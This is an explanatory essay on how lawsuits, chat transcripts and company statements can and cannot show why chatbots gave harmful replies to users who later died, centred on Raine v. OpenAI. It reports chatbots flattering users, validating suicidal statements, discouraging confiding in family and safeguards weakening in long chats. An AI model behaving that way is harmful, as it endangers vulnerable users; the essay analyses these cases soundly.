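# What lawsuits, chat transcripts and company statements can show about the causes of chatbot harm

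## What is being attributed, and what counts as evidence

Attribution here means tracing a harmful chatbot conversation back to its causes. A chatbot answers typed messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue the text it is given. Nearly one in five US teenagers and young adults use AI for mental health advice, a figure that Mock, Chen and colleagues cite in *SAFE-Teen* (2026). Some users have died after such conversations, and families have sued. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) described families still waiting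 to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

In this composite case, which describes no real person, a man has written to a general-purpose chatbot most nights for two months. One night he writes that his family will have an easier time once he is gone. The chatbot answers that wanting peace for the people he loves is generous. It does not ask what he means or mention a crisis line. He dies that week, and his sister finds the exchange on his phone.

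When a user dies after a chatbot gives a troubling reply, there are two causes to investigate. The failure cause is whatever made the system give that reply, such as its training, its instructions or a missing safeguard. The injury cause is whatever brought about the death, which may or may not include the chatbot's replies. Establishing one cause does not establish the other. For example, engineers might prove that a faulty filter let the reply through, but nobody would yet know whether a better reply would have kept the user alive.

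Courts apply the "but-for" test to the injury, asking whether it would have happened without the defendant's conduct. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that bad outcomes typically result from a combination of a user's behaviour, a system's failure and other people's inaction, so someone has to choose which of these to call the cause before trying to prove it. In the dispute over the cause of Adam Raine's death, his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, while OpenAI blames his misuse of the product, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports.

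A death also does not show that the system failed. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that the outcome alone cannot establish a defect, because a sound system can contribute to harm by accident and a defective one can do no harm. The paper's larger thesis is contentious, but this step is hard to dispute. Negligence law similarly guards against hindsight by judging conduct on what people could have known at the time.

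### The parts that can fail

Seven parts of a deployed chatbot can each be at fault: the trained model, the system prompt, the memory, the long context, the safety classifier, the rule that acts on the classifier's score, and the deployer's configuration.

Training shapes how a model behaves, so a fault in training can affect every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter people and agree with them too readily. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suspected several training changes, which had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together.

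The system prompt is the operator's hidden set of instructions, which the model reads before the user's messages. A change to it in May 2025 led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up a South African political topic in unrelated conversations. Mock and colleagues measured how much the system prompt matters for people in distress. They ran 106 scenarios written by clinicians, in 983 variants, on 18 chatbots, with another model playing a teenager. Half of the conversations had no added system prompt, and half had one that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and put safety first. With the added prompt, the failure rate across 22 safety criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. But failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, so a missing instruction cannot fully explain failures on the kind of message in the composite case.

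Memory consists of stored notes from earlier conversations that the system supplies to later ones. The context is everything the model reads when it writes a reply, and it can be very long after weeks of talk in one conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. Warning signs can also be spread across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, written by a dedicated model for use in rare, high-risk situations. If the note is missing or wrong, a dangerous request in a later chat can look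 harmless.

A safety classifier is a separate model that scores messages for risk, such as self-harm content. A rule then turns the score into an action, such as blocking the reply or showing a crisis banner. Suppose a hypothetical rule blocks replies that score 0.8 or higher. A dangerous reply could get through with a score of 0.1 because the classifier misjudged it, or with a score of 0.75 because somebody set the threshold too high. The user sees the same text either way. OpenAI attributed most such failures to classifiers that underestimate severity, and said in the same passage that it was tuning the thresholds. Some products also use a router. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that OpenAI re-routes sensitive conversations to safer models. A routing error can therefore leave a person with the less safe model.

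The deployer is the organisation that offers a chatbot to the public, and the vendor is the company that builds or runs it for them. Sometimes one company is both. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts AI incidents by the roles in the EU's AI Act, also separates the provider of a system from the upstream provider of the component that failed. These distinctions matter because deployers make safety choices too. For example, Meta supplies safeguards with its Llama models that developers can choose whether to enable, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI. The dispute over Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, also centres on configuration.

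These faults can combine. The model report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has separate boxes for data, model, system and deployment context. Ezell and colleagues describe a chain in which design choices make a system prone to fail and circumstances trigger the failure. In the composite case, a flattering model, a two-month context and a high threshold could all be part of the failure cause.

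### Alignment gap or capability limit

If the fault lies in the trained model, it may be an alignment gap or a capability limit. An alignment gap means the model could have recognised the danger and responded well but did not, and better instructions or modest further training may fix it. A capability limit means the model could not have recognised the danger or responded well with any prompt. That calls for a better model, or for keeping the existing one out of such conversations.

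The distinction draws on *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. It counts a model as capable of a task if rewording the prompt, or a small amount of extra training, brings out an ability already there. The model is misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can recognize when the user wants A. When the researchers showed Codex sample solutions with subtle bugs before a new problem, it wrote worse code than when the samples were clean, so it had an ability it wasn't using. They also raised the objection that strange input might make a model incapable of good work in that setting. They thought this unlikely for Codex, whose training data contained plenty of bad code. The objection is harder to dismiss for a two-month conversation with a despairing man, which may resemble little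 in the model's training data.

Either account could explain the reply in the composite case. The model may have recognized the danger and kept up its warm, agreeable manner, or it may have taken "once he is gone" to mean that he was moving abroad. Mock and colleagues came close to measuring this ambiguity. Nine of their chatbots saved the reasoning text they generated before replying. An automated judge failed 58% of the replies when that text mentioned a risk but did not cover every step the situation called for, and 66% when it did not mention the risk. These percentages are approximate because saved reasoning may leave out part of what shaped a reply, and the cases in which the model noted the risk may have been easier.

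Experiments can test whether a model fails to recognize a risk or recognizes it but responds badly, which a reader cannot determine from the reply alone. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models social-media posts from three datasets about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Some prompts included a label describing what the post expressed, some included a response protocol that clinicians had helped to write, and others had both or neither. The label alone did not reliably help. On the main Reddit dataset, it raised the share of risky replies for four of the eight models and lowered it significantly for none. The protocol alone reduced risk in 22 of 24 comparisons. The models could therefore do better when told how, which points to an alignment gap. However, the posts were single messages, and another model scored the replies.

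Failure to recognise danger is still a plausible cause of harm. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the tested model acknowledged risk in its first reply to 85% of prompts about past self-injury without suicidal intent, but to only 27% of prompts about past suicidal thoughts. The model might have recognised risks it didn't acknowledge, so the 27% is at best a rough guide to how often it recognised them.

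### When evidence favours one cause

Evidence favours one cause over another only if it is more probable under the first. A document can be shocking, authentic and relevant and still fail this test. The rule has a simple form, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how much more credible cause A is than cause B before we see the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. The posterior odds compare A and B again after taking the evidence into account.

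The figures in this example are invented. Let A be "safeguards weakened over a long conversation" and B be "the model never recognised the risk", and suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 1. The sister's screenshot shows one bad reply, which has a probability of 0.9 under both A and B, so the odds don't change. The investigator then obtains the whole conversation, which contains good replies in the early weeks and bad ones later. That pattern might have a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. It is four times as likely under A, so the odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% probability for A if A and B are the only possible causes. An investigator who started at 3 to 1 in favour of B would arrive at 4 to 3 in favour of A, or about 57%.

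The figure is 0.2 rather than zero because the man may have written plainly at first and obliquely later, and a model that catches only plain statements would then appear to have deteriorated. The ratio of 4 does not account for a third possibility, that the chatbot stopped referring him to outside help because he declined it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) audited 17 public chatbots and found a referral to outside help in the first reply of 99.7% of 2,550 scripted conversations. After the user declined, the chatbots' average persistence ranged from 0.01 to 9.94 refusals. A chatbot at the low end could therefore produce a record that is good early and bad late within a few messages.

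The same arithmetic applies to the percentages from Mock and colleagues. Replies failed 66% of the time when the model's reasoning did not note the risk, 58% when it noted the risk without a full plan, and 14% when it noted the risk and planned every required step. The ratio of the first rate to the second is about 1.1, so a failed reply barely helps distinguish between those two cases. The ratio of the first to the third is about 4.7, so a failed reply is real evidence that the model had not planned the right response.

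Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, provided that the pieces are independent once the cause is given. Ten bad replies from one night are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The same formula applies to the injury question, where the hypotheses are that the replies contributed to the death or that it would have happened without them. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) points out that full conversations can expose risks that single replies hide, but cautions that two reported suicides after weeks or months of intensive chatbot use "do not establish causation".

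### The stages of a lawsuit and the records

Companies hold much of the evidence that could change these odds, and a lawsuit is one way to obtain it. A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out factual claims and the legal grounds for holding the defendant liable. Each factual claim is an allegation until a court tests it. The defendant files an answer that admits or denies the allegations and adds its defences, but it may first ask the judge to dismiss the case. When considering that request, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so a plaintiff whose case is allowed to proceed has not yet proved any of them.

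In discovery, the next stage, each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. National Law Review suggests that discovery and expert analysis in the chatbot cases may reveal which further safeguards are feasible. At trial, a judge or jury weighs the evidence and, for most civil claims, decides whether the plaintiff's account is more likely true than not, that is, whether its posterior odds are better than even. The parties can end the case at any stage by settling, which usually leaves both causal questions without a finding.

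| Record | Who makes it | Which question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiff's lawyers | Both, as allegations |
| Answer | The defendant's lawyers | Both, as denials and defences |
| Ruling on a motion to dismiss | The judge | Neither; it decides whether the claims may go forward |
| Excerpt: a part of a conversation that someone chose to quote | A family, lawyer, journalist or company | Failure cause, weakly |
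| Full transcript: every stored message, in order and with times | The vendor's systems | Failure cause; also what the person read, and when, for the injury cause |
| Safety classifier scores and the actions that followed | The vendor's systems | Failure cause |
| Deployment record: model version, system prompt, memory, settings and safeguards behind a reply | The vendor and the deployer | Failure cause |
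| Internal documents and sworn testimony | Employees of the vendor or deployer | Failure cause, and what the company knew |
| Company posts and statistics | The vendor | Failure cause across many users, seldom in one case |
| Replay test: repeated runs of one conversation, with one part changed at a time | Engineers or outside experts | Failure cause |
| Medical records, witness accounts and coroners' findings | Clinicians, relatives, friends and officials | Injury cause |

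## Complaints, answers and early court rulings

The public often first learns the details of a chatbot death from a complaint, which lawyers write before they have seen the company's internal records. They start with the legal claims they hope to win and choose facts that fit what a plaintiff must prove for each one. To show that a product was defective, for example, they look for a harmful feature, a safer alternative and a link to the injury. They have no reason to mention conversations in which the chatbot replied well.

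A family can state some facts first-hand, such as what a relative's phone contains. For events inside the company, the family's lawyers rely on news reports, company publications and inference. They can plead such claims "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but has no first-hand knowledge. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, pleaded everything except their own acts and experiences on that basis. Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project's *Complaint* (2025) also accuses up to ten unidentified OpenAI employees of helping to bypass safety tests, and says their names will be added once they are known.

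Courts let plaintiffs allege facts they cannot yet prove because the defendant usually holds the evidence. Lawyers who sign a complaint certify that its factual claims are supported by evidence, or probably will be after further investigation. That makes a complaint more reliable than a rumour, but its account of a company's motives may still be an outsider's guess.

### Why lawyers allege deliberate design

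Under California's strict product liability rules, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it took every care. The Raines' lawyers set out two tests, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Neither test depends on what the designers intended, yet the lawyers wrote in August 2025 that the death resulted from "deliberate design choices".

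They had legal reasons for the phrase. A company can answer claims about a chatbot's words with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, or with Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for material that other people supply. Those defences fit less well against claims about memory, tone or a missing cut-off, because these concern the product the company built. Plaintiffs also have a stronger case under the risk-benefit test if they can point to a safer design. The Raines allege that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, and argue that OpenAI could have stopped conversations about self-harm too. From there, they can easily allege that OpenAI chose not to. Intent also affects damages. In California, a plaintiff who proves malice, which includes conscious disregard for people's safety, can seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish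 the defendant, on top of compensation.

None of this is a finding about training. In law, a product's design includes features its makers never planned, and training can produce behavior in a chatbot that nobody asked for. The lawyers allege that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o, the model Raine used, to flatter people. In the same paragraph, they quote OpenAI's admission that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That admission describes an oversight, and it concerns the April 2025 update, which OpenAI released two weeks after Raine died. A court could find the design defective whether or not the flattery was deliberate, but only training records could show whether OpenAI intended it, tolerated it or failed to notice it.

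### How the Raine complaint changed

In August 2025 the lawyers argued mainly that OpenAI had rushed the release of GPT-4o. They alleged that it brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. They also alleged that the rush led to contradictory rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. They said these rules required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, but also to assume that users meant well and not to ask them what they meant. The lawyers still described the Model Spec as designed to prevent the kind of harm that killed Raine.

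That description disappeared in October, when the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed the *First Amended Complaint*. It added 24 paragraphs alleging that OpenAI had removed its suicide safeguards on purpose to keep users talking, as well as passages about OpenAI's conduct since the lawsuit began. In a *News Alert* (2025), the plaintiffs' side told journalists that the legal theory had changed from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

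The court papers changed less than that suggests. Both versions contain the same seven legal claims, and the lawyers had already alleged malice and conscious disregard in August. The main addition was dated quotations from three versions of OpenAI's guidelines, which anyone can compare with the lawyers' account of them.

In the earliest version, which the lawyers date to July 2022, OpenAI called for refusing requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The Raines describe this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted text is narrower. A person who writes that he cannot go on is not asking for content that promotes self-harm, and the passage contains no instruction for answering him.

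On 8 May 2024 OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the first Model Spec. Its instructions on mental health were to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources where applicable, and not change or quit the conversation. The lawyers quote the first and last of these instructions in their opening summary and omit the two about outside help, although they give the whole passage later.

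The version of 12 February 2025 did not list self-harm as disallowed content. OpenAI dealt with it in a separate section on risky situations, where it told the model to try to prevent imminent real-world harm. According to the *News Alert*, this downgraded the ban on encouraging self-harm. But Edelson PC acknowledged in the amended complaint that the February version still said the model must not encourage or enable self-harm, and argued that this ban could not work alongside an instruction to keep talking.

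The public documents support the claim that OpenAI changed its published rules. Whether the new rules were less safe is a matter of judgement, since a flat refusal can leave a desperate person with no help. The Raines cite a September 2025 open letter from clinicians who wanted ChatGPT to tell suicidal users that it is not human and direct them to people who can help. Their proposal differs from both the 2022 refusal and the 2024 instruction to stay in the conversation.

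The lawyers also give two dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another. Raine started using ChatGPT regularly between those dates, in September 2024. If the rule ended in May, its removal could help explain every bad reply he received, but not why the replies got worse over the months he used it. The amended complaint also retains the August claim that the Model Spec required refusal of self-harm requests. Plaintiffs may plead inconsistent theories and test them against the evidence later, but an investigator cannot count inconsistent theories as support for the same cause.

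### From a published rule to a reply

Publishing a new rule does not alter a model, so these documents are not enough to support the Raines' statement that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT. OpenAI appears to have written the 2022 passage for people preparing training examples, because it tells the reader to take on the task and have the assistant refuse. The Model Spec states an aim. In an interview that the Raines quote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it shows how "we intend for the model to behave". To change GPT-4o's replies, OpenAI had to train the model on the new rules or put them in its system prompt. Only internal records can show whether it did so before April 2025.

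The Raines offer indirect evidence instead. They say that ChatGPT's replies followed the February guidance by acknowledging the feeling, offering reassurance and continuing the conversation, and that Raine's use rose steeply after February. We would expect both if the new rules had affected the model. But a model that had learned from user ratings to be agreeable might reply in the same way, and a teenager whose condition was getting worse might use ChatGPT more often regardless of the rules.

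Data from other users would give a better test, because if OpenAI had put the new rules into the model, their conversations about self-harm should also have changed in February. The Raines allege, on information and belief, that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after the May 2024 change. Such a rise would also be hard to interpret, because more people were using ChatGPT.

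The amended complaint also contains a rival explanation, OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The lawyers use this admission to argue that the company knew of a dangerous flaw, but later call the explanation a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule. If the safeguards weakened gradually, ChatGPT's replies should be good early in a conversation and bad later, whereas a missing rule could produce bad replies from the start. The lawyers say that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. Full transcripts confirming this would be evidence for a missing rule rather than gradual weakening, though a model that failed to recognise the danger could give the same replies.

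### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It made a general denial, according to *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle. A general denial disputes every allegation, so it does not show which ones the company believes are false. OpenAI also pleaded defences including lack of causation, misuse, comparative fault and Section 230. Comparative fault would reduce what OpenAI owes by the share of blame that belongs to others.

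Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported that OpenAI relied on the chats to argue that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. OpenAI said the chats show that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. These claims mainly concern what caused his death. Even if they are all true, they do not explain why the model gave any particular reply.

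OpenAI's misuse defence is more relevant to the failure cause. The company pleaded that Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI can also deny that ChatGPT caused the death, because defendants, like plaintiffs, may plead alternatives. Foreseeability is likely to matter most in that list, because product law generally requires manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee. The Raines allege that a teenager confiding in a chatbot was foreseeable.

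OpenAI's lawyers also claim that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The failure would be a capability limit if no system could have seen through the disguise, but it would look more like an alignment gap if earlier messages had made his purpose plain. The Raines say the messages did make it plain, and allege that ChatGPT wrote that it knew what he was asking. The same messages are relevant to both OpenAI's claim and the Raines'.

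The main claims on each side need different records to check them.

| Record | What the Raines allege | What OpenAI claims |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | OpenAI changed its published rules on self-harm in May 2024 and February 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test with single prompts and 73.5% on one with longer conversations. | The terms of use prohibited self-harm queries and required parental consent for users under 18. |
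| Full transcripts | ChatGPT encouraged Raine's suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In some first exchanges it gave no warning. | ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. He disguised his intentions and described suicidal thoughts from earlier years. |
| Internal records | OpenAI put the new rules into the model to increase engagement. Altman overruled staff who wanted more safety testing. | The company could not have foreseen this use. |

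A verified claim may not support every conclusion a lawyer draws from it. The test scores come from the System Card for GPT-5, the report OpenAI published with that later model. The Raines infer from them that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts, but the scores do not show which other tests the company ran. The longer test may also have used harder questions, in which case length alone would not explain the fall in scores. Similarly, the transcripts can show that Raine described earlier suicidal thoughts, but confirming his medical history would require other evidence.

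In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The company did not give an engineering explanation of the chatbot's replies there, and a defendant has no duty to publish one at this stage. Readers of both sides' court papers can therefore learn very little about what went wrong inside the system, although they can learn a good deal about the dispute.

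### What an early ruling decides

A defendant who wants a case dismissed early files a motion to dismiss in federal court or a demurrer in California state court. At this stage, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. Federal judges also ask whether those facts make the claim plausible, which requires more than a bare accusation but less than proof. Judges do not have to accept legal conclusions, such as the statement that a product is defective, or a description of an attached document that the document contradicts.

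When deciding whether a case can continue, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true. A ruling that lets the case continue is therefore about as likely whether those facts are true or false, so it should not change the odds of any cause of the failure.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known example. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, dismissed one claim and allowed most of the others to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Both rulings make it easier for later plaintiffs to bring design claims, but the judge did not decide whether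 Character.AI had a defect or contributed to the boy's death.

In January 2026, news reports said that Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, had agreed to settle with her and several other families. A settlement usually brings compensation sooner and spares a family a trial. It also ends the case before a jury can decide what happened, and documents from discovery often stay confidential. Companies settle both strong and weak cases because trials are expensive and bring bad publicity. The decision to settle is therefore poor evidence of either cause, and an undisclosed sum provides no further evidence.

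A ruling in April 2026 decided even less about the facts. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court and his estate sued in federal court, both alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal case under the Colorado River doctrine, which lets federal courts step aside when a similar case is under way in a state court. Seeborg refused, Legal Newsline reported, but he only had to decide whether the two suits could proceed at the same time.

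His reasoning is still useful for attribution. Seeborg wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. Both suits concern one man's conversations, so the chatbot's failure may have the same cause in both. But proof that the chatbot contributed to one death would not settle whether it contributed to the other.

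The Raine case has moved slowly. In February, Judge Stephen Murphy paused the coordinated lawsuits, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a new judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). KQED reported that the families were still waiting in December 2026.

### Whether many complaints strengthen one another

By then many people had sued OpenAI with similar stories. Each new complaint is further evidence only if it is independent of the earlier ones.

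The coordinated California cases, known as JCCP 5431, show how much complaints can depend on one another. The original petition covered eight lawsuits. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven of them on the same day in November 2025, one with a third firm. The Tech Justice Law Project had also helped write the first complaint in the eighth, the Raine case, so it worked on all eight. The firms said in their memorandum that the Raine complaint built in large part on their earlier work against Character.AI. Judge Murphy added four more cases, for a total of twelve. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it.

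The shared drafting shows in the wording of the filings. In August 2025 the Raines' lawyers listed five harmful features of GPT-4o: its memory, human-like manner, flattery, habit of prolonging conversations and constant availability. The memorandum repeats this list word for word as an allegation common to all eight cases. It also uses the same description for each person, including "AI-related delusional disorder" even for Adam Raine, although the complaints in his case centre on suicidal thoughts. This repetition shows that the lawyers share a theory, but it isn't independent evidence for that theory.

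Coordination does not provide that support either, because courts can group cases without finding that they have the same cause. Murphy found that the cases were complex and suitable for joint management, which is a decision about efficiency. The petitioners relied on an appeal ruling that favoured coordinating about 600 breast-implant lawsuits, even though the manufacturers, designs and injuries differed.

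The state lawsuits of 14 October 2026 are also closely related. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately but shared counsel, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages in their complaints. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. They cite suicides, bad medical and tax advice, the collection of children's data and autonomous agents that break into computers. A state could win by proving that OpenAI's safety claims were false, without showing why the chatbot gave any particular reply.

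Several complaints are much stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose one complaint doubles the odds that GPT-4o had a certain fault. Eight independent complaints of that strength would multiply the odds by 256 (2⁸). If seven lawyers had copied the first complaint and added no facts, all eight together would only double the odds. The real cases fall between the two, because the lawyers share a theory but their clients had separate conversations.

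Those conversations are the best reason to take the number of lawsuits seriously. The people in the California cases include teenagers and adults in their forties, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that they knew one another. ChatGPT wrote its replies to them before any lawyer was involved, so any similarity among the replies cannot come from lawyers using a common template. If ChatGPT discouraged several strangers from confiding in their families, in similar language, that is evidence for a fault in the model rather than an oddity in one person's chat. Tests outside the courts, such as those by Mock and colleagues, add support because plaintiffs' lawyers did not choose the conversations.

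The lawyers chose the clients, however. The two firms said they were investigating dozens of other possible claims, and they had good reason to file the ones that best fitted their theory. They also said ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Lawyers could probably find a dozen similar conversations among so many people even if the fault was very rare. A group of matching complaints can suggest that a fault exists, but it doesn't show how common the fault is or that it affected a particular person.

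An investigator could reduce this problem by comparing full transcripts from clients of different law firms with a random sample of other users' conversations from the same weeks. If the harmful pattern also appeared in the random sample, the lawyers' choice of clients could not explain it.

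## Chat excerpts, full transcripts and safety flags

Very few people have read a whole chatbot conversation that ended in a death. Most know these conversations from excerpts that a relative, lawyer, journalist or company chose. In the composite case, the sister has one screenshot. If it is genuine, it proves that the chatbot produced those words, so the company can't claim that its product would never write such a thing. But it shows very little about what came before and after, or how often the chatbot wrote like that.

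### What an excerpt can establish

A screenshot alone is weak proof of a chat, because anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking one. A copy of the account's data is better, because the company can check it against its own records. Before a jury in an American court sees a chat, the party offering it needs enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine, such as a relative's testimony about where it came from. The party doesn't have to prove this with certainty.

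In the Raine case, the family found Adam's ChatGPT conversations after his death. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a US Senate committee that they got into Adam's phone about a week after he died and thought they were looking for bullying or trouble on social media. The family's lawyers later gave Adam's ChatGPT account data to The Washington Post, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own Life*. OpenAI relies on the same chat history in its defence, and in public the two sides have argued about which parts were selected, not whether they were forged.

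Selected excerpts can't show how often a chatbot gives dangerous replies. Suppose a user receives 10,000 replies. If one in 200 is dangerous, there are 50 dangerous replies, and if one in ten is, there are 1,000. A lawyer could find fifteen to quote in a complaint in either case. Because the quotations are about equally likely at both rates, they can't show whether dangerous replies were rare or common. Similarly, if a company publishes fifteen kind and careful replies, they can't show how common such replies were.

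Cuts within a conversation also hide its sequence, and Edelson PC's amended complaint contains two examples. In one, the lawyers replaced a reply from ChatGPT with a bracketed note saying that it "initially resists, providing crisis resources". Raine then wrote that he was building a character, and the lawyers quoted ChatGPT's next reply, which answered his question. The note is candid, but readers can't see the wording of the protective reply as they can with the dangerous one.

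The other example is the last reply Raine received from ChatGPT, which the lawyers quoted in pieces. They first quoted the sentences in which ChatGPT treated his wish to die as understandable, ending with an ellipsis. Sixty-four paragraphs later they quoted more of the reply, including a request to talk "before you lean into anything final". The lawyers argue that this request kept him in the conversation when ChatGPT should have sent him to someone who could help. They may be right, but someone who read only the first excerpt would not know that ChatGPT had made the request.

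When one side in a lawsuit quotes selectively, evidence rules let the other side bring in the missing context. Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies to the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate. Under that rule, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require the introduction of any other part, or any other statement, that should in fairness be considered with it. Section 356 of California's Evidence Code, which applies to the Raine case, lets the other side introduce the rest of a conversation on the same subject, along with anything needed to understand the quoted part.

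Neither rule automatically lets a jury see a whole account. The jury would probably not see Raine's questions about geometry, but it would almost certainly see the crisis message represented by the square brackets. Both rules apply only to evidence, and a complaint is not evidence. Lawyers can therefore file selected quotations, and newspapers can repeat them for years, before a judge has occasion to apply either rule.

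### The dispute over Adam Raine's chats

The Raines' lawyers gave totals as well as quotations. They counted 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. They also alleged that OpenAI's system had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduced the passage containing these figures on the day the Raines sued. The same figures appear in the October amended complaint, where a later paragraph specifies that the 377 messages were Raine's own.

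OpenAI based its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit on what it called a "full reading of his chat history", Insurance Journal reported, and its count of more than 100 referrals includes both "crisis resources and trusted individuals". The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else. In the post that objected to selective quotation, published the same day, OpenAI said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly and had given the court the transcripts under seal. Readers therefore couldn't check OpenAI's conclusion against the transcripts.

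In a note added to the post on 17 December, OpenAI said that the Raine family had chosen to keep only a select portion of the transcripts under seal, and that the company would follow the court's decision about the rest. In California a judge can seal a record only after finding an interest that outweighs the public's right to see it. Both sides had respectable reasons for their positions, OpenAI to keep a teenager's messages private and his parents to have them read, so neither position is strong evidence of what the transcripts contain.

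The two sides disagree less about the crisis referrals than the headlines suggest. In a New York Times story reprinted by Oman Observer, Matthew Raine said he had seen helpline messages repeatedly in the chats. His lawyers conceded in the complaint that ChatGPT sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources" and that it answered a series of explicit statements of suicidal intent with gentle suggestions to seek help. They also alleged that it often gave no warning. The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in the account data, Free Press Journal reported.

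| Total | Who counted | What the total leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT | The Raines' lawyers | Whether ChatGPT was discouraging suicide or discussing it in some other way |
| 377 flagged messages: 23 scored above 90%, 158 between 50% and 90%, and 196 at 50% or less | The Raines' lawyers, who attribute the flags to OpenAI's system | How ChatGPT replied to each message |
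| More than 100 referrals to crisis resources and trusted individuals | OpenAI | Which messages they answered, and what else the same replies contained |
| 74 warnings against suicide | The Washington Post | What the newspaper counted as a warning |

OpenAI's total and the newspaper's can both be right, because a suggestion to talk to an older brother would be a referral to a trusted individual but might not count as a warning against suicide.

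The lawyers stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Raine did. But the main US crisis line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, so any reply that gives its full name mentions suicide. A hundred referrals with three mentions each would account for 300 of ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions. Chatbots also tend to write more than their users. If ChatGPT wrote six times as many words as Raine, the two used the word "suicide" at the same rate. The ratio would be informative only if ChatGPT often raised the subject when Raine had not, and we can't tell from the totals who raised it.

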